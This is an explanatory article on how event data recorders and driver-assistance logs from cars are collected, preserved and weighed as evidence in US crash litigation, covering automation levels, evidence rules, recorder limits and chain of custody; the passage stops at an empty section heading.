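# Machine-Generated Logs as Evidence in Autonomous Vehicle Litigation

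## The questions a court asks about a vehicle's log

Modern cars keep electronic records of their operation, and after a crash those records can become evidence. Most new cars in the United States have an event data recorder (EDR), usually built into the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Cars with driver-assistance or self-driving software may also keep a driving-system log, a much wider record that can include sensor data, the objects the software detected, the path it planned, the warnings it gave and whether the driver or the software was in control. Lawyers, police and safety investigators use both kinds of record, though they often need the manufacturer's help to read them.

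In an ordinary case, a car drifts out of its lane on a highway at night and hits a truck parked on the shoulder. The driver, who was alone, says the software was steering. The manufacturer says the driver had switched off the steering assistance by turning the wheel a few seconds earlier. Nobody outside the car could have seen which account is right. An engineer may be able to work out the car's speed and angle from the wreckage, but not whether the driver or the software was steering, because the front wheels turn the same way in both cases. Apart from the word of two parties with a lot to lose, the only evidence on this point may be a time-stamped log entry for the moment the software switched off.

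Both accounts can also be partly true. If the assistance switched off four seconds before impact, the driver may be right about how the drift began and the manufacturer right about how it ended. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has a crash-reporting order that covers a crash if the system was on at impact or at any time in the 30 seconds before, according to a May 2026 notice in the Federal Register. That broad window works for collecting reports, but a court deciding who was at fault has to examine what happened within those 30 seconds.

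### Who was driving

Driver assistance is software that helps a driver who stays responsible. Automated driving is software that does the whole driving task within set limits. The boundary falls between Levels 2 and 3 on a six-step scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* gives a plain version of the scale:

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
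|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or steps in briefly in an emergency | Drives and monitors |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, continuously | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Does all the driving until it can no longer operate | Stays available to take over |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a limited service area | Rides |
| 5 | Does all the driving on any road, in any conditions | Rides |

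SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to the feature in use at a given moment, not to the car. The same car can be at Level 3 in a traffic jam, at Level 2 a mile later and at Level 0 once the driver switches everything off. Someone therefore has to establish which feature was on at the relevant second, which a brochure cannot show. NHTSA notes that some companies also mislabeled features under earlier versions of the reporting order, filing driver assistance as automated driving or the reverse.

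The level of automation matters because it determines what the driver and the automated system were each supposed to do. NHTSA tells consumers that the driver is responsible for driving the vehicle through Level 2. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver, because the definitions are based on the role the designers expected a person to play, regardless of how well the person played it.

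Suppose the car in the example had a Level 2 system. Proof that the software was steering would not clear the driver, who should have been watching the road. It would also raise the question of whether the manufacturer sold a defective system or gave too little warning of its limits. The case against the manufacturer would be much weaker if the software was proved to be off, although the driver could still argue that it switched off without a proper alert. With a Level 4 system, proof that the software was steering would matter more, because a passenger has no duty to watch the road.

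The automation levels describe how driving is divided between a person and the system, but they don't determine liability. Whether someone was negligent or a product was defective depends on the law of the state where the case is heard. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Gless, Di and Silverman, in *Ca(r)veat Emptor*, class the vehicle as fully autonomous, Level 4 or 5, yet prosecutors charged the backup driver with negligent homicide. Uber had hired the driver to watch the system and take over if necessary.

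A dispute with a private owner will usually involve a vehicle at Level 2 or below, because most vehicles people can buy are at those levels. NHTSA says on its consumer page that every vehicle now for sale in the United States needs the driver's full attention, but it also describes Level 3 features as "not widely available", which suggests that some are available. Robotaxis are an exception because passengers hire them rather than buy them.

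### From the crash to the verdict

Before there is a lawsuit, a lawyer for the injured person will normally write to the car's owner and the manufacturer to ask them to keep the car and its data, because a repair shop may discard a damaged computer and a company may delete old files on schedule. If a party loses, alters or destroys evidence it had a duty to preserve, courts call this spoliation, and a judge can penalise that party.

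The lawsuit begins when the injured person, now the plaintiff, files a complaint and serves a copy on the defendant, as U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains. In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over relevant material the other asks for. In a case like the one above, the plaintiff asks for the driving-system log and whatever is needed to decode it, which is just as important.

In pretrial motions, which come next, one side may ask the judge to exclude the log or to bar an expert from interpreting it. Either side may also ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. An outline of a civil case from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas describes the judge's task on summary judgment as deciding whether the parties really dispute any fact that matters. If everyone accepts a log entry showing that the steering assistance was off, a claim that requires it to have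 been on may never reach a jury. If the driver's expert gives a solid reason to doubt the entry, the parties have a factual dispute and the case goes on.

At trial the parties present their evidence, and in a federal civil case the jury must ordinarily be unanimous. The court enters judgment on the verdict, and the loser may appeal. Appeal judges mostly review the trial judge's rulings, including the decision to admit the log, and do not hear the evidence again.

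Few cases reach trial. Gless, Lederer and Weigend (2024), in *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?*, cite federal court figures showing that trials before a judge alone have made up under 1 percent of civil cases disposed of in every year since 1998, with jury trials about twice as common. A pretrial ruling on a log may therefore mainly affect the amount for which the parties settle. Many crash cases are in state courts, which have their own evidence rules. The exception the article names is California, but most states model their rules largely on the Federal Rules of Evidence, so the federal rules are a reasonable guide to those states.

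The same log can be used in proceedings with different aims. A civil plaintiff seeking compensation must show that the claim is more likely true than not. A prosecutor seeking a conviction must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant has a constitutional right to confront the witnesses. Congress gave NHTSA its powers "to reduce traffic accidents and deaths and injuries", according to the statute quoted in NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of crashes and cannot punish or regulate anyone. An investigator can reasonably recommend a design change based on a reading of the log that would be far too uncertain to convict a driver.

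### Admissibility and weight

The judge decides whether a log is admissible, meaning whether the jury may see or hear it. The jury then decides how much weight to give the log when it determines the facts, and it may largely ignore a log the judge has admitted. Where there is no jury, the judge makes both decisions under nearly the same rules.

Admissibility often depends on facts that the parties dispute, such as whether the file came from the car in question and whether the engineer decoded it by a sound method. Rule 104 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets two thresholds for these preliminary questions.

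Rule 104(a) covers most of these questions. The judge must find the fact more likely than not (a "preponderance of the evidence"). The Supreme Court set this standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), and it does not appear in the rule's present text. At this stage, the judge does not have to follow the evidence rules, except those on privilege, and so can rely on, for example, an engineer's written statement that the jury will never see.

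Rule 104(b) applies when evidence is relevant only if some other fact is true. Under *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the side offering the evidence must present enough proof for a jury to reasonably find that fact more likely true than not. The judge decides only whether the proof meets that standard, not whether the fact is true.

The second threshold is lower, and it depends on what a reasonable jury could find rather than on what the judge believes. Suppose the manufacturer offers a log file and the driver's lawyer objects that it came from another car of the same model. After hearing a technician explain how he copied the file, the judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is the right one. The judge would have to exclude the file if Rule 104(a) governed, but genuineness falls under the lower threshold. If a reasonable jury could believe the technician, the jury decides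 whether the file is genuine. Now suppose the lawyer objects instead to the method the manufacturer's engineer used to work out from the file who was steering. Rule 104(a) governs the reliability of an expert's method, so a judge who thinks the method is 40 percent likely to be sound must exclude the opinion.

The older reason for having two thresholds is that judges would severely limit the jury's fact-finding role if they decided these facts themselves, according to the official comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the Minnesota Legislature. The federal drafters add that the lower threshold suits questions that a jury can answer as well as a judge, with little risk of being misled. Whether a technician copied the right file is plausibly a question of that sort, much more so than whether a piece of decoding software works.

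Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules, reports that the committee has found decisions that applied the lenient test to requirements that belong under the strict one (Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Many courts had also treated the reliability requirements for experts as matters of weight, which helped prompt a 2023 amendment to Rule 702, the expert-evidence rule. A judge who answers every technical objection to a log with "that goes to weight" leaves the jury to resolve an engineering problem that the judge was supposed to screen first.

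The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would add the more-likely-than-not standard to Rule 104(a). It would also replace the present test in Rule 104(b), so that judges would decide all questions of relevance by asking whether a jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant. The public can comment until February 15, 2027, and the earliest the amendments could take effect is December 1, 2028. They would probably change little about how judges treat logs, since both standards already exist in the case law.

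### Four tests, and two kinds of entry

Gless and colleagues, in their article on criminal trials, list six evidentiary concerns for data from a device. For a vehicle's log, four questions do most of the work:

- Is it genuine? The side offering the log must give the jury enough to find that it is what that side says it is, for example the log of this car on this night.
- Is it hearsay? The hearsay rule generally keeps out a person's out-of-court statement when a party offers it to prove that what it says is true, and it probably does not reach data that a machine produced by itself.
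- Is it reliable? Where reading the log takes expertise, the judge must find it more likely than not that the expert has enough data and has applied a sound method to it.
- What does it prove? This is the question of weight, and it belongs to the jury.

Passing one test does not help much with the next. A genuine log can still be wrong, and Furman's committee points out that genuineness is a much lower bar than reliability.

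The difficulty of the last two questions depends on the kind of entry. A recorded measurement, such as wheel speed, is a logged value taken from a sensor. Even this involves some processing, because sensors count the rotation of each wheel and a program averages the four. But an expert can explain each step and compare the result with tyre marks or footage from a passing camera.

A recorded inference is a conclusion the software has logged, such as "this driver is drowsy". In *Ca(r)veat Emptor*, Gless and colleagues describe a Swiss case from 2015 in which a driver hit a motor scooter and seriously injured its rider. The car had issued several drowsiness alerts before the collision, and the prosecutor relied on them to charge the driver with driving while unfit. The driver accepted a penalty order without a trial and said publicly that he had been suffering from undiagnosed sleep apnoea.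 No court appears to have examined the alerts.

A drowsiness alert is difficult to examine in court. The detector may combine steering movements, eyelid movements and sitting position, and the car does not store all the data used in the calculation. Engineers also choose the threshold at which the alert sounds. Gless and colleagues observe in *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* that a manufacturer worried about its own liability has a reason to set that threshold low. A low threshold is sensible in a safety feature but rather unfair when the alert is used as evidence against a driver. The alert log is still decent evidence that the driver received a warning, but it is much weaker evidence that the driver was drowsy. A prosecutor who offers it to prove drowsiness therefore needs much more supporting proof than one who offers it to prove the warning.

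The same article sorts devices into those that store data and those that draw conclusions from it. A modern car does both, so it seems better to sort its log entries individually. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar point to the federal rule-makers when she suggested that a draft rule on "machine-generated evidence" should cover "computer-generated conclusions" instead.

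It is not always easy to tell which log entries are measurements and which are inferences. In the crash with the parked truck, the decisive entry might be "driver override". The force on the steering wheel is a measurement, but the driver's intent to take over is an inference from it. A startled or half-asleep driver could have applied the same force.

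## What vehicles record and what they leave out

An entry such as "driver override" can settle a dispute only if a computer in the car saved it. A car's records are spread over several computers. Besides the event data recorder (EDR), the driver-assistance computer may keep a record, cameras may store video, and the infotainment unit holds traces of phones connected to it. Some cars also send data to the manufacturer's servers. The federal recorder standard covers only the EDR.

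### The event data recorder

The standard for event data recorders (EDRs) is Part 563 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Manufacturers that install EDRs must follow it, but it does not require them to install one. It covers passenger cars and light trucks built since September 2012, but not heavy trucks or the largest pickups. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) estimates that 99.5 percent of model year 2021 light vehicles have a compliant recorder.

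While the car is running, the event data recorder (EDR) holds the last few seconds of data in temporary memory, continually overwriting older data. It copies those seconds into permanent memory when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Because a crash may cut off the main battery, a capacitor powers the copying.

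For the seconds before a crash, the event data recorder (EDR) must save the car's speed, how far the driver was pressing the accelerator, and whether the driver was braking. It records the brake only as "on" or "off", so a foot resting on the pedal can look the same as an emergency stop. During the crash, it saves the change in speed 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second, along with seat-belt status and airbag timing. Steering-wheel angle, engine speed, and the activity of the anti-lock brakes and stability control are optional, but a manufacturer that saves them must use the standard format. The definition of an EDR excludes audio and video.

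The required values do not include a date, a time of day or a place. Instead, the recorder counts how many times it has powered up and saves that count when a crash occurs. If the saved count is 4,210 and the count at download is 4,211, the record probably belongs to the latest collision. A gap of several hundred suggests an earlier collision.

The recorder must permanently lock the data from a crash that deploys an airbag, but not the data from lesser events. It keeps up to two of these lesser events, and once its memory is full, the manufacturer may either let a new event replace an old one or leave the new one unrecorded. If a crash did not deploy the airbags, a hard impact in the tow yard could therefore overwrite its record.

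The trigger can also miss collisions with people outside the car, because a heavy car hardly slows when it hits someone. *A Compendium of Passenger Vehicle Event Data Recorder Literature* (Bortles, Biever and colleagues, 2016) describes 37 tests in which General Motors vehicles struck a pedestrian dummy at 5 to 39 mph. The recorders saved data in only 16 of them. In another test, a Chevrolet hit a stationary motorcycle at about 12 mph and its recorder saved nothing. The car weighed 4.6 times as much as the motorcycle, so it would have lost only about 2 mph if the two had moved together after the impact. These recorders predate Part 563, but the current trigger would not require a recording of the motorcycle crash either.

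Manufacturers must ensure that a tool for reading a vehicle's event data recorder is on the market within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. Police and independent experts with lawful access to the car can therefore usually read the recorder themselves.

### From five seconds to twenty

The original standard requires five seconds of pre-crash data at two readings a second, or 11 readings of each value. In December 2024, NHTSA raised this to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 201 readings. The change covers speed, accelerator and brake, plus engine speed, anti-lock brakes, stability control and steering if the car saves them.

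Congress told NHTSA to find out how much recording time investigators need, and the agency commissioned a study from Virginia Tech. The researchers found that five seconds was too short to capture the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. Those figures may be too high, because the researchers treated any steering angle other than zero at the five-second mark as a manoeuvre already under way, even if the car was only following a bend. SAE's recorder committee also objected that few of the cars in the sample had recorded steering at all.

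The second half of the study used recordings of ordinary driving, and its results differ a lot by type of crash:

| Type of crash | Seconds needed to capture the driver's actions in 90 percent of cases |
|---|---|
| Rear-end | 12.3 |
| Intersection | 16.0 to 18.6, depending on the number of lanes |
| Drifting off the road | 6.0 |

The case for recording 20 seconds of pre-crash data depends heavily on intersection crashes, where investigators want to see whether the driver slowed for a stop sign. General Motors told NHTSA that eight seconds was more than enough. If a car drifts into a parked truck, eight seconds would probably cover the drift but could easily miss an earlier warning or handover that explains it.

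The new requirement was to apply from September 2027. Manufacturers objected that many recorders would need more memory and larger capacitors. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave them more time, although the agency estimates that the upgrade costs only $0.87 to $2.20 per unit. A quarter of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must now comply in the production year that starts on September 1, 2028. The share rises to half the next year, three-quarters the year after, and all vehicles from September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until September 2033. A correction to *Event Data Recorders* (2026) clarified that the delay covers accelerator and brake data as well as speed.

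Two cars built in 2030 may have very different recorders, so a lawyer will not be able to tell from the build date alone which kind a car has. Manufacturers may comply early, but five-second records will remain common in court for years because older cars stay on the road.

### What can happen between two readings

At 70 mph, a car travels about 51 feet between readings at the old rate of two per second and about 10 feet at the new rate of ten per second. Suppose the driver presses the brake 1.4 seconds before impact and releases it 0.3 seconds later. A recorder that takes readings at 1.5 seconds and 1.0 second before impact will record the brake as off both times, and someone reading the printout could conclude that the driver never braked.

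At the old rate of one reading every half second, a recorder has a 40 percent chance of missing a 0.3-second brake press made at a random moment. At ten readings a second, about three readings would catch it. A firm press of that length would slow the car by roughly 3 mph, which could show in the speed readings even at the old rate, so an expert should check them before concluding that the driver did nothing.

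The timing of each reading is also imprecise. A footnote in the standard allows a reading labelled one second before the crash to come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. A car travelling at 70 mph covers 113 feet in 1.1 seconds. NHTSA left this tolerance unchanged when it raised the sampling rate.

The recorded values are not synchronised with one another, so the speed and brake status on the same line of a printout may come from slightly different moments. NHTSA concedes that true synchronisation may not be possible for data from a car's internal network, but expects faster sampling to reduce the uncertainty. The new recorders should show the order of a driver's actions much more clearly, but they may still not show exactly how long before impact each action came.

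### How accurate the readings are

Bortles and colleagues, who work at a crash-reconstruction firm, collected 187 publications on event data recorders (EDRs). They found 27 papers that compared EDR readings with independent measurements, 18 of which covered speed before the crash. At steady speeds, the errors were small, and the recorder read too low more often than too high.

In one of the early tests, Lawrence and colleagues checked three General Motors vehicles at steady speeds in 2003. Bortles and colleagues left the results out of their calculations because the paper presented them only as graphs, but judged them generally consistent with the other results.

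Hard braking produces larger errors. In one test, the recorder read 12 mph too low at 35 mph, and in another it read 7 mph too low at 50 mph. An EDR usually calculates speed from wheel or transmission rotation, and under hard braking the wheels turn too slowly to match the car's actual speed. The error is greatest as heavy braking begins and tends to shrink once the anti-lock system starts to work. These two results are outliers, but many drivers brake hard just before a crash, when the readings matter most. A low reading would favour a driver accused of speeding.

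Errors can also go the other way. Wheels that spin under acceleration make the reading too high, as do tyres smaller than the originals.

Part 563 requires speed readings to be accurate to within 1 km/h, but it defines speed as the value indicated by a system the manufacturer chooses. A recorder could therefore apparently meet the standard even if its readings differ considerably from the car's true speed.

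An event data recorder (EDR) uses an accelerometer to measure the change in speed during a crash. In a 2015 study, researchers mounted three recorders on a crash-simulation sled and found average errors of 0.3 to 4.3 percent. Errors can be much larger in a severe crash. When a Lexus hit a fixed barrier at about 50 mph, its EDR recorded a change in speed about 20 mph too low. The crash had broken the recorder's mounting, and the forces had probably exceeded the 50 g that its sensor could measure. Under Part 563, recorders in cars built after September 1, 2014 must indicate when a sensor has exceeded its range.

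Some errors arise only in decoding the data. After one set of low-speed tests on Ford vehicles, researchers ran the data through revised software, and the largest underestimate fell from 1.8 to 1.3 km/h. The small difference came from the software. A tool for Hyundai and Kia vehicles gave plainly inaccurate figures for some cars from the 2010 to 2012 model years, before the makers had fully phased in the federal standard. An expert therefore needs to know which software version produced a report and whether it supports the car in question.

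A crash can also interrupt the copying of data into permanent memory. If the backup power runs out before copying finishes, whatever is still only in temporary memory is lost. Each record therefore includes a field showing whether it is complete, and readers should check that field before treating a missing value as meaningful. Twenty seconds of data take longer to write, so manufacturers asked for time to fit larger capacitors.

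Part 563 requires the data to survive federal crash tests and remain readable for at least ten days. But it exempts the accelerator, engine speed and brake readings, presumably because laboratories tow the test cars into the barrier. The accelerator and brake readings are among the most useful for determining what the driver was doing.

### The missing value

Even when accurate, these readings do not show whether a person or software was steering the car that hit the parked truck. Steering-wheel angle, if the car saves it, does not show this either. Part 563 does not require an EDR to record whether driving software was engaged, and neither the 2024 amendment nor the 2026 rule changed that.

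An expert can sometimes partly infer what the records leave out. If the car held a steady 70 mph on a level road with the accelerator at zero, some kind of cruise control was probably on. But ordinary cruise control, which does not steer, would leave the same pattern, so the expert could not tell from these data alone whether the car was steering itself.

The NTSB told NHTSA that, to understand crashes involving driver assistance, investigators need more data than the standard requires. NHTSA agreed that additional data might help, but said the subject was outside the scope of a rulemaking about recording time. It may address the subject later. Some manufacturers already save such data voluntarily.

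In 2026, a group from the engineering body IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt a standard for a separate recorder that timestamps switches between human and machine control. The agency declined, again because the request went beyond its proposal. The standard covers only Levels 3 to 5, so it would not have solved the problem in most disputes with private owners.

The longer recording time could make the gap worse, leaving a court with four times as many seconds of braking data but no record of whether driver assistance was on. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group for manufacturers, warned that some companies might free up memory by no longer saving optional values, including the status of driver assistance. NHTSA accepted that some might have to reallocate memory, but said Congress had told it to prioritize recording time. The later deadlines make this loss of data less likely, since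 manufacturers can add memory when they next redesign a model.

### The other records

A lawyer will usually have to look beyond the EDR for evidence of who was in control. Part 563 sets most of the details in the EDR row below, but the other rows describe typical arrangements, which vary by manufacturer and model.

| Record | What starts it | What it may hold | What may erase it | Who can read it |
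|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | A sharp change in speed, or an airbag | Speed, pedals, seat belts, airbag timing | A later event, unless an airbag fired | Anyone with the commercial tool and lawful access |
| Driver-assistance computer | A warning, a change of control or a crash | Warnings, software status, detected objects | Newer data or a software reset | Often only the manufacturer |
| Cameras | Driving, or a detected event | The road, sometimes the driver | Newer video | Anyone, if the format is ordinary |
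| Infotainment unit | Everyday use, or a phone connection | Contacts, call logs, places, times | The user, or newer data | Specialists with forensic tools |
| Manufacturer's servers | An upload from the car | Whatever the manufacturer collects | The company's deletion schedule | The manufacturer |

The number of readings per second and the length of time each record covers also vary. Gless and colleagues point out in *Ca(r)veat Emptor* that, without standards, programmers and manufacturers decide what to save and how anyone can retrieve it. A lawyer cannot assume that two brands, or even two versions of the same software, keep the same entries.

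The driver-assistance computer is the most likely to have recorded when the steering assistance switched off. According to Gless and colleagues, driving assistants record each alert they issue, but EDRs do not record these alerts. Gless and colleagues expect future automated driving systems to store each activation and deactivation, the reason for a deactivation, and each request that the driver take over. The recorded reason may be an inference, as with "driver override", so a record of the underlying steering force would also be useful.

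Video is useful because people can check it without relying on the software's conclusions. If a log records that the car detected a bicycle, footage from the front camera may show whether one was there. In the Arizona case against Uber's backup driver, prosecutors relied heavily on dashcam footage of the driver, not on any automated assessment of the driver's fitness. Jurors can judge for themselves whether a person in a video is watching the road, but they cannot do that with a drowsiness alert. However, a camera has a limited field of view, and video of the road alone rarely shows whether a person or the software was steering.

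The infotainment unit can supply the time and location that an EDR lacks. Some units also copy contacts, emails and call logs from a connected phone. The call logs may help show that the driver was on a call, but they do not show who was steering. The unit's clock may also differ from other clocks in the car.

A copy on the manufacturer's servers can survive a fire that destroys the car. But it will contain only what the car sent, and a crash that cuts the power or the mobile connection may stop the upload before the last few seconds of data go through.

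### A proposed black box

Researchers at Cardiff University and the technology company Thales have proposed a recorder that saves data without waiting for a crash. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper for a USENIX symposium on vehicle security, Setiadji, Anthi and colleagues (2025) criticise current recorders for saving data only after a trigger. They add that a car's computers lack a common clock and the messages on its internal network carry no timestamps, so an analyst may struggle to put events in order. They are also concerned about forgery, since earlier research showed that an attacker could plant false data in an EDR by sending fake messages over the network.

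The prototype is a small computer, built from parts costing less than £120, that plugs into the car's diagnostic port. It logs every message it receives from the network, along with the GPS time, the time on its own clock, and the car's position. It also periodically challenges the car's computers to give a correct key and report their software version, which could expose a device that someone had added or altered.

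The team tested the prototype on simulated networks, one of which took its driving data from a truck-driving video game. The recorder lost no messages at 1,000 a second, about twice the rate in the simulated vehicle. At 2,000 a second, it lost between 1 and 20 messages in seven of nine runs, so the paper's claim of robust performance up to that rate is somewhat overstated. At 3,000 a second, it lost as many as 520 in a run and logged a few anomalous messages of unknown origin. The anomalous messages could be worse for a court than missing ones, because someone reading the log might take them for real commands.

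The design only partly fixes the problems the paper identifies. In the sample log, four messages share one GPS timestamp, which is precise only to the second. The log preserves their order, but a lawyer could not use those times to place a brake press within a half-second window. The identity check can help show that the genuine brake computer is connected, but it does not prove that this computer sent every message bearing its label.

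Setiadji and colleagues leave crash resistance, privacy and the security of the stored log to future work. Even a finished version of their black box could save only what passes over the network it is plugged into. If the driving software sends no message on that network when it hands back control, the black box will have no direct record of the handover.

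## Copying the data and keeping a chain of custody

After the crash with the parked truck, the entry showing when the steering assistance switched off may be in a computer that starts writing data again as soon as someone opens the driver's door. An examiner has to copy the data without changing them, and whoever offers them in court has to account for everything that happened to them before then. The chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence and what they did to it.

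### Securing the wreck

A car's computers draw battery power even with the ignition off, and many start up when someone unlocks or opens a door. Each start can cause data loss, so version 3.2 of SWGDE's *Best Practices for Vehicle Infotainment and Telematics Systems* (2024), from a working group of digital forensics specialists, advises investigators to keep starts few and short. It also advises them to photograph whatever the screens show, then shut the car down before anyone looks for fingerprints or DNA, since that work can start the computers again.

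For most cars and trucks with factory-fitted infotainment, the order is:

1. Turn the car off, release the hood latch to reach the battery later, and take out every key fob. Put the fobs in a container that blocks radio signals.
2. Close all the doors, open the driver's door for five seconds, close it and wait about two minutes.
3. Check that the screens and lights have been dark for 30 to 45 seconds, then wait another 60 seconds.
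4. Disconnect the battery.

Waiting gives the computers time to save their data and shut down normally, though a crash may already have cut the power. Safety comes first, because removing an airbag module incorrectly can fire the airbag, and a damaged electric car can give a dangerous shock. Examiners also disconnect antennas or remove the SIM card so that the car cannot exchange data if it wakes up.

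Restoring power to a driving computer can change or destroy data unintentionally, because the computer resumes its ordinary work. It may write new log entries, delete old files to make room, or install a pending update. If it can reach the manufacturer's server, it may also carry out instructions queued there. *Automobile Event Data Recorder Forensics* (Singleton, Daily and Manes, 2008) describes some Ford engine computers that kept 25 seconds of data, including speed, in a continuous loop. A crash did not lock the loop, so restoring power overwrote the data. In the lawsuit over a 2019 Tesla crash in Key Largo, Florida, the parties also disputed how the car's driving computer had been handled.

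Before removing a module, the examiner photographs it in place and records its part and serial numbers, because an EDR carries no unique mark tying it to a particular car, as Singleton and colleagues warn. They also found that examiners typed the vehicle identification number into the Bosch retrieval tool, the main commercial reader, which accepted any correctly formatted number from a supported manufacturer. A report could therefore show the right number but contain data from another car.

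### Reading the memory

The least invasive way to read an EDR is through the diagnostic port under the dashboard. But the port works only if the car's electrical system has power, and powering it may also turn on the car's other computers. An examiner can instead connect a cable directly to the module and power it from the reading tool. This usually requires taking part of the interior apart, but the rest of the car can stay off.

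An examiner can also remove the memory chip from its circuit board and read it separately, a method known as chip-off. The module's own software never runs, so it cannot start an update or a deletion. But removal can destroy the chip, and its contents may be encrypted or in a format that only the manufacturer can decode. It makes sense to try less invasive methods first, unless starting the module is the main risk to the data.

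Some modules have no commercial tool that can read them. *Forensic Acquisition and Analysis of Unsupported Lexus Infotainment Modules* (2026) describes a way around the lock on the memory cards in certain Lexus units, which the standard forensic products could not read. Examiners can sometimes recover data from damaged devices too, as NTSB investigators did from a fire-damaged recorder after a crash in Spring, Texas. When nothing else works, SWGDE's fallback is to photograph the active screens.

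If the examiner can access the storage directly, they make a forensic copy, which is an exact copy of everything on the device. A write blocker prevents anything from being written to the original during copying. The examiner then computes a hash of the original and of the copy. A hash is a short number computed from the data, and it changes if any of the data changes. If the hashes match, the original goes into sealed storage and all analysis takes place on the copy. The custody log should record who takes or returns either one, when and why.

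A download from an EDR is not quite a forensic copy, because the tool requests data and the module's software supplies it. Singleton and colleagues monitored the traffic while the Bosch tool read the recorder from a 2001 GMC pickup. The tool read the memory three times, and some bytes differed between passes. More bytes differed when they ran several downloads in quick succession. The saved file did not contain the original data from the three passes, though they still thought the information in the report appeared complete. They tested only one truck's recorder, with 2008 software, but an expert who downloads a recorder twice should not be alarmed if the two files differ slightly, as long as the speed and brake values agree.

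### What matching hashes prove

Suppose a log file contains four speed readings: 70, 70, 66 and 58 mph. A toy hash could multiply each reading by its position in the list and add the results:

(70 × 1) + (70 × 2) + (66 × 3) + (58 × 4) = 640

The technician records the result, 640, on the day of copying. A year later, the other side's expert runs the same calculation on her copy. If someone has changed the 66 to 56, she gets 610 and knows her file differs from the one the technician copied.

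Someone could cheat the toy version by raising the first reading to 72 and lowering the second to 69, which gives 640 again. Examiners use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong proof that the copy has not changed since the technician computed the first hash.

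The Bosch tool's own check was much weaker. *The Forensics Aspects of Event Data Recorders* (Daily, Singleton and colleagues, 2008) identified it as CRC-32, a checksum designed to catch accidental damage. Anyone who knows the method can alter a file and compute a new value to match. The software also never displayed the value, so an examiner could find it only by opening the raw file in a special editor. Computing a separate hash and sending it to the other side the same day is safer, because nobody can then replace both the file and the hash unnoticed.

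A matching hash shows only that the data have not changed since they were copied. If a tow-yard worker reconnected the battery on Tuesday and the computer overwrote part of its log, a copy made on Wednesday will still match its hash. A match also doesn't show that the data were accurate. If the wheels were slipping under hard braking, the last speed reading could be 58 when the car was really going 66, and the copy would preserve the wrong number. Federal evidence rules allow a qualified person to certify matching hashes in writing instead of testifying, but the certificate has the same limits.

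Comparing independent records can reveal errors or alterations that a hash cannot. In *Vehicle Data Forensics and Legal Considerations*, Williams describes a fatal crash in which a Ford Explorer's EDR recorded 101.2 mph 1.5 seconds before impact and 91.3 mph at impact. The corresponding speeds calculated from satellite positions in the infotainment unit were 103.8 and 94.9 mph. The two modules measured speed in different ways and their results differed by less than 4 mph, so a serious error or alteration in either record is unlikely.

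### The manufacturer's copy

A connected car may leave two records of the same event, one in the wreck and one on the manufacturer's server. The wreck goes to a tow yard, a police garage and perhaps a laboratory. The uploaded data pass over a mobile network into the company's systems, where software may convert or trim them and a deletion schedule applies. Each copy needs its own chain of custody from the moment of upload, because even a careful record of the wreck's movements doesn't show who had access to the server.

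An expert has to compare the entries in the car's copy with those in the manufacturer's server copy, because hashes won't show whether they match. If the server stores the data in a different format, the hashes will differ even when every value is the same. A hash that the manufacturer computes when it exports a file can only show whether that file has changed since the export. If both copies show the steering assistance switching off 4.1 seconds before impact, later tampering with that entry in just one copy is unlikely, though both would repeat an error the car made before uploading. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as an interrupted upload or a wrong clock.

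Disconnecting the battery protects only the copy in the car. SWGDE tells examiners to take separate steps to preserve any data held elsewhere, which in practice means a prompt letter or court order to the company. Another drawback of isolating the car is that any data it had not yet sent will exist only in the wreck. That drawback seems acceptable, because an examiner can still recover those data from the car but may never recover data deleted by a remote command.

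### Who may read the recorder

In the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the U.S. Congress made the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the lessee. Nobody else may access the data except in five situations:

- A court or an administrative authority with jurisdiction authorises it. The data must still meet that body's standards for admitting evidence.
- The owner or lessee consents in writing, electronically or in an audio recording, or agrees to a subscription that describes how the data will be used.
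- The NTSB or federal vehicle-safety regulators retrieve the data in an authorised investigation and do not disclose the owner's identity.
- Emergency medical responders need the data.
- Researchers use the data for traffic safety and do not disclose the owner's identity.

The Act uses the federal recorder standard's definition of an EDR, so it does not appear to protect the separate driving-system log, which is more likely to show whether the driver or the system was steering. It also has no penalty for violations and no rule excluding data obtained through them.

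In civil cases, the parties often agree on access to the data. Goody and Goody (2023), in *Using event-data recorders in your vehicle-accident cases*, advise plaintiffs' lawyers to let the defence download a client's recorder if the defence agrees to share everything it obtains. This avoids paying for a second download, although a cautious lawyer would also send an expert to watch.

Ownership can change after a crash, particularly when an insurer pays for a wrecked car and takes it over. The New York statute published by FindLaw gives the power to consent to whoever owns the car when someone accesses the data, so it appears that an insurer or a salvage buyer could agree to a download that the driver would have refused. The federal Act does not specify the date on which ownership is determined.

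### Whether police need a warrant

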